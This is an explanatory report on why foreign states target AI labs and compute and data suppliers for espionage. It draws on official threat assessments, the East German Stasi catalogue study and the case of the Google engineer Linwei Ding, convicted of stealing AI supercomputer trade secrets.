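# Which AI Labs and AI Suppliers Foreign States Are Likely to Spy On

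## What makes a firm a target of state espionage

State espionage is the secret collection of information by a government, or by people acting for it. Much of it targets other governments' armed forces, diplomacy and plans. Governments also spy on companies, and the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, or a body it controls, is called economic espionage. American cases from the past twenty years have involved aircraft engine makers, oil companies and chemical firms. Artificial intelligence has added three kinds of potential targets. Frontier labs train the most capable general AI models. Compute suppliers design, make or rent out the chips used for AI, or supply the equipment to make them. Data vendors collect, label or sell the data that models learn from, or supply the people who produce it.

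No intelligence agency has the staff to spy on every AI lab and supplier. Skilled hackers are scarce, a source inside a company can take years to place, and every operation risks exposure. States therefore choose their targets, and outsiders can partly work out how they choose from court cases, leaked documents and intelligence agencies' public warnings.

### From a government's wants to a copied file

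A government usually decides what it lacks before it begins an operation against a company. China's government makes some of these decisions public. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study by a Washington think tank on technology policy, lists the main plans: the 863 Program of 1986, a long-term science programme of 2006, and Made in China 2025, which Beijing launched in 2015 to achieve breakthroughs in ten high-value sectors. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* lists ten products that Chinese industrial policy singled out in 2024, including humanoid robots, quantum computers and very large "intelligence computing" centres. These plans are a good public guide to what Chinese intelligence collectors have been asked for, although they do not order theft and engineers can meet many of their goals through ordinary research.

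An intelligence agency, or a contractor working for it, then chooses which firms to target to get what the state wants. In China, the agencies responsible are the Ministry of State Security, which is the civilian foreign intelligence service, and the intelligence arms of the People's Liberation Army. Kozy (2022), who formerly worked for the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike, argued in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the ministry took the lead in economic espionage after 2015 largely because it combined its own staff with hired hackers. Contractors don't need barracks or physical training, and the ministry can deny knowing them. Leaked documents from one contractor, I-Soon, show that it worked on projects for Chinese government, military and state-owned clients, and it reportedly sold its clients data taken from its targets. A business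 like that has its own reasons to prefer an easy victim to an important one, so a contractor's break-in is weaker evidence of what the ministry wants than a break-in by the ministry's own officers.

The next factor is access. Kozy described one case in which ministry officers paid contractors to break into a European organisation's network. The contractors used tools from the Russian criminal underground to move from machine to machine, then gave the officers direct access. Kozy could not tell what the officers wanted there.

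Once inside, the intruders try to copy what they came for and send it out before anyone notices. They often have little time. The median attacker spent ten days in a network before detection in 2023, down from sixteen the year before, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant cited by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. But Russian hackers had reportedly been inside the Ukrainian telecom company Kyivstar for about seven months before they wrecked its systems in December 2023.

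The material then has to reach someone who can use it, which can take considerable organisation. In 2021 US prosecutors charged people tied to the ministry's Hainan branch over a hacking campaign that ran from 2011 to 2018. According to ITIF, the conspirators worked with university staff to recruit hackers, as well as linguists who could interpret the stolen documents. *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, describes a more commercial case, in which two Iranians were charged after allegedly hacking American software companies and selling the software to Iranian universities, military bodies and government offices.

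### Intrusion, insiders and suppliers

Network intrusion is the best-known method, and it often starts with an email. In 2009 a Google employee clicked a link in a message and let in the hackers of Operation Aurora, who stole some of the company's source code and attacked several dozen other corporations. Many intruders now target "edge" devices instead (the routers, firewalls and remote-access boxes at the border of a network) because security teams see little of what happens on them. Others use no malicious software, only the administrative tools already on the victim's machines. Defenders call this "living off the land", and it is hard to distinguish from a system administrator's normal work.

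The second route is through insiders. ITIF divides them into employees who leave with files, those who stay and keep passing material on, and those who give others access. Another kind is the planted employee. North Korea places IT workers with falsified credentials in companies that do not know whom they are hiring and may mail them work laptops. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, infers from this in its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) that insider access threatens even targets with strong technical defences.

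Suppliers offer a third way, as a 2017 attack through CCleaner, a popular program for tidying up computers, shows. Hackers put a back door in the software and infected 2.2 million customers worldwide. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, they targeted only 18 companies, including Intel, Samsung and VMware, and went on to infect 40 computers. The Center counted seven significant attacks of this type in public reports in 2017, compared with four in the previous three years combined.

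Governments can also get technology openly. The Center reproduced a chart that lists ten channels through which China acquires technology, including joint ventures, company purchases, research partnerships and laws that force foreign firms to store data in China. Intelligence services are one of the ten. Most of the others are not espionage when people use them honestly, but they affect the motive for it, since a state has less reason to steal technology it can buy.

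### What an AI company has worth taking

The most discussed asset is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, so a thief who copies them avoids the expense of training it.

Code is worth less by itself, but it contains the methods by which a lab trains models and runs them cheaply across thousands of chips. Research notes record which ideas worked and which ones wasted months of computing time. An employee can memorize a fair part of what the notes contain, and security software cannot detect that. Most chip designs belong to the compute suppliers, and they are of little use to a thief without a factory able to make the chips. Training data can be costly to assemble, especially when experts write or grade it by hand.

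A firm's user records can also make it a target. People type business plans, medical worries and unpublished code into chatbots, and some of those people work for governments. An intelligence service might want these records even if it had no interest in building AI.

A state can also copy part of a model's ability without entering the company's network, by training another model on the first one's answers. Engineers call this distillation.

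The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged it "very likely" (a probability of 75 to 89 per cent on its scale) that AI labs and similar organisations are now more prominent targets. The judgement covers hackers in general, including criminals, rather than states alone, and it rests on information up to September 2024.

### Seven criteria

Seven criteria help explain why states spy on some companies and not others. They combine considerations that recur in official assessments and court cases, though no agency publishes them as a set. The first five are reasons to target a firm, and the last two, usability and ease of entry, affect whether the effort is worthwhile.

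*Technology strength* means that the target has something few others can make, even if it is mundane. For example, companies spent about $120 million developing food packaging coatings without the chemical bisphenol-A. Rivals could not simply work out how to make these coatings, so the trade secrets were worth stealing. Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, had access to the secrets of six firms and agreed to pass them to a Chinese company. A US jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021.

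A *technology gap* exists when the spying state wants a technology that it cannot yet make or buy. Even if a firm leads the world in a product, its lead won't attract a state that already makes the product well enough. Jet engines are the standard example of a gap. Yu Long, who had worked at the research centre of the American engine maker United Technologies, said he aimed to "help China to mature its own aircraft engines". Federal agents arrested him in 2014 as he tried to fly to China with documents on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Kozy thinks China's leaders took up hacking in the early 2000s to close gaps that would otherwise have taken years of research and billions in development spending.

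*Bulk personal data* means that the target holds records on very many people. Hackers who broke into the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources department, took personnel files rather than technology. Chinese intelligence later used such data to choose further targets, according to Kozy, who ties the theft to the same group of contractors that had prepared a campaign around China's C919 airliner. The same team may therefore work on closing a technology gap one year and on stealing personnel files a few years later. Such files have probably become more valuable, because software can now find patterns in them that even a large team of analysts would miss.

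*Onward access* means that the target's systems lead into those of its customers or partners. In 2020 Russian state hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and customers installed it. The hackers probably wanted access to those customers rather than SolarWinds' own secrets. Similarly, the Chinese group that security researchers call APT10 broke into companies that run other firms' IT and used them to reach engineering, telecoms and aerospace businesses.

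*Government and military work* can make a firm a target because it gives the firm information on a state's plans, forces or officials. American contractors with security clearances are the obvious example. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center found that most detected Chinese operations against US private industry focused on cleared defence contractors or on IT and communications firms that serve governments and companies worldwide. This is also evidence that states target firms for onward access, and the two reasons are often hard to separate.

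*Usability* asks whether the spying state has the people, machines and know-how to use what it takes. A drawing of an aircraft part does not teach anyone how to make it. When the American aircraft company McDonnell sold airliners to China, Beijing demanded in return that Chinese factories build increasingly large parts of them. The journalist John Fialka, cited by ITIF, found that Chinese fighters began to appear with better fuselages and aluminium skins once those factories had learned to make nose cones and fuselages for airliners. This was a deal, not theft, but it shows how much of a technology depends on practical experience. Ms. You, the Coca-Cola engineer, evidently understood this, because at her next employer she photographed laboratory equipment in restricted rooms so that her Chinese partner would know which machines to buy.

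*Ease of entry* depends on how weakly the target is defended and how many people can reach what the spies want. Universities do badly on both counts because they are meant to be open. In 2018 US prosecutors charged nine Iranians connected with the Mabna Institute with stealing research from more than 144 American universities, which had spent about $3.4 billion to procure and access it. The same group also broke into 36 American businesses. Prosecutors alleged that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had ordered the thefts. The UNC6508 campaign has since sought AI research in universities and hospitals.

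Ease of entry also changes faster than the other criteria. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) has warned that frontier AI models help attackers find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders sometimes have hours to respond instead of days or weeks.

### What the official assessments support

Three published assessments cover most of this ground, with different emphases.

The 2018 list from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center is the most direct on technology. Published four years before ChatGPT, it names the areas of highest interest to foreign collectors. These include artificial intelligence, big data analysis and high-end computer chips under information technology, and the equipment for making integrated circuits under manufacturing. It also describes hacking as a "relatively low-cost, high-yield" way to get at intellectual property, which amounts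 to ease of entry. It comes closest to usability in its chart of Chinese channels, which lists partnerships with US government laboratories as a way to acquire the soft skills needed to run such laboratories.

Canada's assessment fits the criteria best. Besides the passage on AI labs, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security devotes an entire trend to onward access. It calls this trend vendor concentration, meaning that a few dominant suppliers serve entire sectors and attackers target them. Another trend concerns commercial services with both civilian and military customers, which the Centre considers almost certain targets. Much of the evidence for that trend is about wartime disruption, such as Russian attacks on satellite links used by Ukraine's army, so it only partly supports the criterion of government and military work. On bulk data, the Centre thinks foreign services very likely use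 AI to find people of interest. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Operations and analysis* lists private companies and universities among the targets of foreign interference and espionage.

ODNI's 2026 assessment treats AI far more prominently than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed, but its chapters on AI and hacking describe no theft of AI secrets. According to those chapters, the United States leads in AI and in the design of advanced chips, while China aims to overtake it by 2030 and is working to depend less on it for both. These facts suggest a motive for espionage, but the chapters do not make that connection. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) faulted the assessment for understating cyber risks in general.

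Officials wrote these publications as warnings and did not test their claims, which rest partly on classified material that outsiders cannot check. The Canadian and US governments also share intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How China, Russia, Iran and North Korea differ

China seeks the widest range of information. ODNI calls it the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government and private networks, and Canada also ranks it first. It collects technology for its industry and armed forces, as well as government correspondence, commercial intelligence and information on critics abroad. Nearly every asset an AI company holds could therefore interest some part of the Chinese state. China also has a large AI industry that could use stolen research, so it scores high on usability, where other states may not.

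Russia mainly seeks political and military intelligence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says Russian spies target Canada because it belongs to NATO, supports Ukraine and has a presence in the Arctic. Software suppliers and cloud services are useful to Russian spies because breaching one can give access to many customers. Russia also seeks technology, as a secondary aim. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center reported Russian operations against American energy, healthcare and technology companies, and expected them to continue because of Russia's weak economy and military modernisation.

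Iran spends much of its espionage effort on opponents of the regime, and on Israel and Saudi Arabia. Its economic espionage reflects the needs of a country under sanctions, and has targeted defence and aerospace firms, petrochemical companies and, as the Mabna case shows, universities. ODNI notes that Iranian hackers have succeeded against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents, and gives Albania as an example.

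North Korea mainly wants money. ODNI estimates that its cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year, which it uses to pay for weapons. Its hackers also spy to fill gaps in its weapons programmes. A North Korean who gets a remote job at an AI firm may want only the salary, so it is hard to infer a motive from the hire alone.

Other states also spy on companies. Canada's assessment has an entry on India. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center acknowledged that some countries with closer ties to the United States, which it did not name, also steal American technology, often by exploiting the access those ties give them.

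### A rough calculation of expected gain

The firms with the most valuable secrets tend to have the money to guard them, so a state with a limited number of teams has to weigh the value of a firm's secrets against the difficulty of stealing them. The simple formula below illustrates this trade-off. No agency is known to use it, and the numbers are invented.

Expected gain = p × u × V − C

Here p is the chance that the operation succeeds, V is what the material would be worth to a state able to use all of it, and u is the share of that worth this particular state can realise. C is the cost of trying, including the damage if the victim's government finds out. The first five criteria raise V, usability is u, and ease of entry raises p and usually lowers C.

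| Target | p | u | V | C | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended lab | 0.02 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weakly defended university | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

For the lab, the sum is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the university, it is 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 = 2.2. The university is the better target by a factor of more than four, even though the lab's secrets are worth ten times as much.

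However, a small increase in the chance of getting into the lab would change this result. If the chance were 5.4 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the two targets would come out equal, and one bribed employee could make that difference. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Fifty independent attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 64 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a company that catches one intruder usually tightens its security against the next, but a patient agency can still try more than once.

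The formula also assumes that gains are interchangeable, which is wrong when a government wants one particular design. No number of university break-ins can substitute for that design, so the agency will keep trying the hard target. The formula works better for an agency that collects broadly than for one seeking something specific.

### Attribution, and who gets into the record

Every case above depends on an attribution, which is a judgement of who was responsible, given with a stated level of confidence. Attributions vary in strength. A conviction such as You's means that a jury heard the evidence. An indictment sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, but no court is likely to test it if the accused stay in China or Iran. Governments also name culprits outside court, sometimes based on intelligence they will not release. Security companies work from the intruders' malicious code,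 rented servers, habits and choice of victims.

All of these traces can mislead investigators. Chinese officers buy tools from foreign criminals, as in the European break-in. Russian and Chinese hackers route their traffic through the home routers of unsuspecting Canadians and Americans. In early 2021, several Chinese groups, some with suspected ties to the army and others to the Ministry of State Security, attacked Microsoft's Exchange email servers with the same exploit, so an investigator could not identify the service responsible from the exploit alone.

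Some of the support for any set of criteria, including the seven here, will be circular, because analysts can attribute an attack to a state partly on the basis of who the victim was. In the Night Dragon campaign, which began in 2008, hackers took bidding data and exploration plans from American oil companies. Information flowed back to China, but the state's exact role remained unknown. ITIF still discusses the campaign among Chinese state operations and notes that its targets resemble those of later ones. That is reasonable in itself, but an analyst who blames China partly because the victim is the kind of company China targets cannot then use the case as new evidence of what China targets.

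Some espionage also never becomes public, so a fall in detected intrusions may not mean there was less spying. The security firm FireEye counted 60 network compromises by Chinese state-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had agreed in September 2015 that neither government would steal intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage, and the fall looked like compliance. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom ITIF quotes, warned at the time that the hackers might merely have become stealthier. The count is also consistent with a third explanation, suggested by Kozy's history: the army, whose operations were easy to detect, was reorganising, and the work was passing to a ministry with better tradecraft.

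Several factors affect whether an espionage operation becomes public. The victim has to notice it, which companies with good security teams are more likely to do. The victim also has to be willing to disclose it, and a firm that has lost its main secret may keep quiet for fear of alarming customers and shareholders. Prosecutors can arrest an engineer at an American airport far more easily than a hacker in Hainan, so insiders appear in court more often than hackers. Most of the governments and security firms that publish in English are Western and write about the West's adversaries. Outsiders seldom see a spy service's own files, although they did after East Germany collapsed.

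Large technology companies look for intruders and sometimes announce what they find, so lists of known espionage cases overstate how much a firm's technological strength matters. Small laboratories, universities and minor suppliers miss more of the intrusions against them, so ease of entry probably matters more than those lists suggest.

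## East Germany's spying and other tests of the criteria

Researchers can study East Germany's industrial spying through the spies' files. The foreign intelligence arm of the Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept an electronic catalogue of what its informants sent back. The catalogue happened to survive the upheaval after the Berlin Wall fell, and it includes successful operations, which court records mostly miss.

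In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used this catalogue to estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Their working paper of the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the data and method at length, with somewhat different figures.

### What the Stasi collected

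The catalogue lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information, which 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. The median informant sent four items, while one source at the East German embassy in Washington, codenamed Froebel, sent 5,344. The informants in the West were typically engineers or scientists in middle-ranking jobs, and few were leaders in their field. This fits the criterion of ease of entry, because a company has many such employees and they can often reach the documents a spy wants.

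Much of the collecting began with a request from industry. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip", a memory chip that East Germany was struggling to make. Two informants delivered chip technology and a sample in 1988, and the Stasi recorded the request as partly fulfilled. By then the Stasi had a branch office inside the company. The case is a clear example of a technology gap, which Western governments had helped to create by restricting exports of advanced goods to the communist bloc.

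About two thirds of the reports that Glitz and Meyersson could tie to an industry concerned computers, electronics and office machines. They matched reports to industries using the keywords that Stasi evaluators had given each report, five or six on average. The economists assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries. The online appendix to their published article gives the example of a report tagged with machine building, car manufacturing and painting robots, which counts once for machinery and once for motor vehicles. A report on bucket-wheel excavators counts towards no industry, because its keywords were too rare to make the list. Of all the reports, 18.6 per cent matched none of the 16 industries.

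### Did the stolen information raise productivity?

The economists measured total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They then checked whether West Germany's lead shrank faster in industries about which the Stasi had received more reports. In simplified form, their equation is:

Change in gap = ρ × reports + η × patent gap + θ × current gap + industry effect + year effect

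The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, and the change is over the next three years. Reports are counted over the previous three years, per million euros of the industry's output. The patent gap stands in for the difference in research because no consistent figures for research spending exist. The industry effect allows each industry its own trend, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected all industries at once. If ρ is negative, spying narrowed the gap.

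In their working paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimate ρ at −0.049. An industry with 1.4 more reports per million euros of output (one standard deviation) therefore had a gap about 7 per cent smaller after three years than it would otherwise have had.

This correlation could be misleading because the Stasi might have sent its informants into industries that East Germany already expected to lose or win. A fast-moving West German industry would also produce more documents to steal while pulling further ahead. The economists therefore separately examined informants who were already active in 1970, whose positions could not reflect the Stasi's later priorities. They also used the departure of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or lost their jobs. Both approaches gave a larger effect than the main estimate. Finally, they compared the same reports with productivity in 18 other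 developed countries, which had no access to the stolen material, and found no overall relationship.

The Stasi rated only 2.8 per cent of its graded reports "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect. The grades are an imperfect guide to a report's effect, however, because reports graded as low in value also seem to have helped more than average ones did.

Spying also helped most where East Germany was close behind. The estimate of ρ was −0.388 where the gap was smallest and −0.032, statistically indistinguishable from zero, where it was largest. This is probably because engineers who nearly have a technology can understand what spies give them. No other study offers such direct evidence for usability.

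The Stasi did not choose its targets on that basis, though. It collected most heavily on electronics, where West German productivity in 1989 was about five times East Germany's, compared with about three times across all 16 industries. East Germany's leaders had decided in the 1970s to become a world power in computing, and the Stasi set its priorities accordingly. The spying did help, because the working paper's estimates imply that the gap in electronics would have been about 6.6 times without it. But a state may keep spying on an industry even when it can use only part of what it steals, so the technology gap may predict targets better than usability does.

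### The cost to East Germany's own research

East German organisations later filed fewer patent applications in industries with more stolen information, while West German patenting did not change. Glitz and Meyersson interpret this as copying crowding out original research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work they draw on, had judged the whole programme a failure because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson disagree. In their simulations, East Germany still gains overall after accounting for the lost patents.

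Patents are an imperfect measure of engineers' work here, because a copied design is not new and an engineer who copies one successfully may have nothing to patent. The fall in patents could therefore reflect a shift toward copying as much as a drop in the amount of work engineers did.

The programme was also cheap, if the surviving figures are right. The last head of the foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that the service's annual operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million Deutsche Marks. The working paper estimates the benefit in 1988 at around 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks. The paper advises caution about the comparison, and an operating budget may well leave out salaries and other costs.

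Some of the stolen knowledge outlasted East Germany. Hünermund and Hipp (2024), in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, traced more than 25,000 East German inventors after 1990, when most of their old employers closed or were broken up. Inventors in fields that had received more stolen Western knowledge were more likely to find a new employer and keep patenting. This suggests that they had learned more from the material than how to copy particular products.

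### How far the East German result reaches

The study covers only sixteen industries, and the 240 observations in its main analysis come from overlapping three-year periods, so they contain less independent information than 240 separate observations would. When Glitz and Meyersson used separate periods instead, the main productivity result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). The main estimate was not statistically significant when they used output per worker, a simpler measure of productivity (p = 0.125). The size of the effect is also uncertain. The working paper's simulation implies that East Germany's relative productivity would have been about 6 per cent lower without spying, less than half the published figure.

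The study also measures what industries gained, and does not compare the companies the Stasi targeted with similar ones it ignored. It is therefore good evidence on usability and some evidence on the technology gap, but it cannot test the criteria of bulk personal data or onward access. East Germany also had unusual advantages, because its spies and engineers shared a language with the people they were stealing from, and East and West Germany had been a single economy before 1945.

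Research on recent cases provides better evidence of what the victims lost than of what the thieves gained. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) compiles 164 publicly disclosed incidents of espionage against American firms, with China as the beneficiary in 80 per cent of them. Revenue and research spending at the targeted firms fell by about 40 per cent within five years. Firms where the attempt had failed showed no such decline, which makes it more likely that the theft itself caused it. Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained a larger share of world exports in the affected industries, but they are less sure of this result because Chinese exports were also rising in industries where espionage had failed.

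If this holds, an American company's estimated loss from a stolen secret is a poor guide to the secret's value to Beijing. The losses were also concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a technology stays valuable for longer. AI companies spend heavily on research, and their technology loses value quickly. But the data mix state espionage with thefts that served a commercial rival, such as when a manager at an American sprinkler company passed its pricing plans to a Chinese competitor. They also leave out incidents in which only customer data was stolen, so they cannot show whether bulk personal data attracts spies.

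### Which countries hack each other

Akoto (2024) compared pairs of countries in *Who spies on whom?* and found that state-sponsored hacking is most common between countries that make similar things. One would expect most economic espionage to be between countries with different industries, because a state would steal from countries that make what it cannot.

Akoto's finding can be consistent with a technology gap, because two countries can both make aircraft engines while one makes them much better. The country with the worse engines has a reason to steal, and it has factories and engineers able to use what it steals. The finding therefore fits the East German evidence that stolen knowledge is most useful to a close follower. It also fits a simpler explanation, that countries with similar industries compete for the same customers.

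Trade could make spying more or less likely. In *International trade and cyber conflict*, Akoto (2021) writes that stolen secrets can raise a country's production, but discovery can bring sanctions that hurt it. A state that sells a lot to its victim has more to lose. In *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage* (2025), Akoto argued that American efforts to cut trade ties with China may drive more state-sponsored hacking. Similarly, East Germany relied more on spying as the Western embargo tightened. However, the benefit of each spy report was about the same in industries that could import freely as in those that could not, so an embargo may increase the desire to steal without making theft more productive.

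Unlike the Stasi catalogue, studies of hacking also suffer from reporting bias, the subject of the article *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*. This bias might explain some of Akoto's result, because advanced industrial countries make similar products and also have the security companies that find intruders.

### Matching victims to a five-year plan

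If Chinese hackers attack the industries that Beijing wants to develop, China's published plans should predict the victims. Hmaidi (2023) argued that they do in *Here to Stay*, a report for the German think tank MERICS. She drew on a European database that attributed 240 attacks to China, more than to any other country. More than 78 per cent of the Chinese attacks up to 2021 involved data theft, compared with 60 per cent for Russia. Hmaidi supported the link to the plans with examples, such as the hacking group APT40, which targeted naval research at universities, but she did not test it statistically.

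But a plan covering most advanced industries will match most victims, whatever the hackers are doing. In one of Hmaidi's examples, the victims were a pharmaceutical company, a law firm, aerospace and defence firms, and makers of electronic components. She described the group as in line with Beijing's priorities, but almost any set of technology companies probably would be.

If a plan covers most industries, an attack on a listed industry is only weak evidence that the hackers follow the plan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the listed industries contain 80 per cent of the firms that hackers might plausibly attack. Hackers who had never read the plan would hit a listed industry 80 per cent of the time. If hackers who followed it did so 95 per cent of the time, each matching victim would multiply the odds that they follow the plan by only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. Even ten independent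 matches would multiply the odds by less than 6. If the plan covered only 10 per cent of firms, a single match would multiply them by 9.5.

Hmaidi recognises part of the problem. She calls a match with a government's known goals the weakest basis for attributing an attack, and she included only groups that several independent sources had tied to the Chinese state on other grounds. But she later cites the hackers' choice of targets as evidence that they work for the state, which makes her argument partly circular again.

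The timing of attacks is better evidence. Hmaidi reports that Chinese scanning of networks in Alaska rose sharply in 2018, just before an Alaskan trade delegation was due to visit China. That same year, a Chinese group targeted the carmaker Daimler one day after it cut its profit forecast because of tensions between Washington and Beijing. A five-year plan would not explain these dates, although anyone who looks through hundreds of attacks will find a few striking coincidences. The cases also suggest a different motive from the one in the plans, which is that negotiators and investors wanted to know what the other side was thinking.

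A proper test would start with a list of companies that includes those not known to have been attacked. It would compare firms of similar size and security in industries that the plan lists and industries that it doesn't, and check whether attacks rose after an industry was added to the plan. The test would work best with narrow requests, such as Carl Zeiss Jena's application for a 1-megabit chip, because they point to a shorter list of likely targets than any five-year plan does.

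### Can a thief use what is stolen?

The main argument against the value of technological espionage is that a design leaves out much of what its makers know. Economists call the missing part tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes from experience and is hard to write down. Examples are knowing which supplier's metal cracks, or how to tell that a machine is drifting out of adjustment. More complex products have more of these details, and the details affect one another more. The thief has to rediscover them by trial and error while the original maker improves the product.

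Cold War history gives this argument some support. The Soviet Union often struggled to use the technology its spies obtained, and The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that these acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. East Germany did better. It had reverse-engineered more than a dozen foreign computers by 1970, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was building 80 to 100 machines a year. But West Germany's lead in electronics widened over the next decade and a half.

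The argument is weaker for software, because a stolen copy of a program is the product itself, identical to the original. The same is true of model weights, which a thief can use without knowing why the training worked. East Germany got most of the benefit of its spying from a few excellent reports, and a complete set of weights could be worth more than thousands of ordinary documents.

That advantage applies only to the stolen model. Building the next one requires data, a lot of computing power and people who know which experiments are worth running. Stolen research notes would mostly help a team that already trains large models. Glitz and Meyersson found the same pattern in industries close to the frontier. Tacit knowledge protects chip production much better than it protects AI models, which gives a state a reason to recruit people as well as steal files. Hmaidi notes that the Chinese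 chipmaker SMIC hired many engineers from Taiwan's TSMC, at least doubling their pay.

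## Google: AI chip secrets taken by an employee

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal documents about its AI supercomputers while he looked for work in China and then set up a company there. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the trial judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files. The theft convictions stand, and both sides are appealing.

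### What the files described

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job was to make graphics processing units (GPUs), AI chips that Google buys from another company, work efficiently. The job also came with permission to read about the rest of the system.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the stolen secrets fell into seven categories. Three concerned the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip that Google designs itself. They covered the chip's main parts, the machines built around it and the software that manages it. Two more concerned Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two concerned the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data so that a server's main processor doesn't have to.

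The files were valuable because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. A single chip would take far too long. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and they sit idle while they wait for data. Fast networking shortens the wait, and good management software keeps the chips supplied with work.

This matters more to a country that cannot buy the best chips. The United States restricts their sale to China, so Chinese companies need to get more out of the ones they have. If a hypothetical company's 10,000 chips did useful work 30 per cent of the time, raising that to 45 per cent would add as much computing as buying 5,000 more. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) similarly argues that Chinese firms could use systems like Google's to make up for gaps in their hardware. FDD is a Washington think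 tank that wants more such prosecutions.

The TPU designs would have been harder to use without an advanced chip factory. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, so a thief could have wanted them for commercial reasons unrelated to China's national plans.

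Nobody has shown how useful the files would have been in practice. *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the prosecution's experts testified that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that Google had spent more than ten years developing. His lawyers said he never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. Ding did have some tacit knowledge of the system, because he had worked on it.

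### How the files left, and how Google caught him

Ding began uploading files on 21 May 2022. He copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. A plausible reason is that the new PDFs lacked the names, formats and labels of the original documents.

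Within a month, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, emailed Ding about an offer to be its chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

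In November Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors at a Beijing conference run by MiraclePlus, a programme that funds and advises start-ups. According to a company document he circulated that month, Zhisuan's people had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. China's government sponsors such programmes to attract researchers working abroad, offering them salaries, research funds or laboratory space. Ding wrote in the application that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

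Google first noticed a problem in early December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google let him keep his network access. Later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

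On 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the year of uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning his badge at his American office on three days when he was in China, including the day he signed the statement. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

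### What the jury had to decide

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, then added the espionage charges in February 2025. Theft of trade secrets requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner and knowledge that the owner will be harmed. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent. It does not require orders from an intelligence service. Prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that an intelligence officer recruited, paid or instructed Ding, so even the original verdict did not make him a spy in the usual sense.

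At trial, prosecutors pointed to the talent programme and to presentations in which Ding cited China's national AI policies. They also presented evidence that he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

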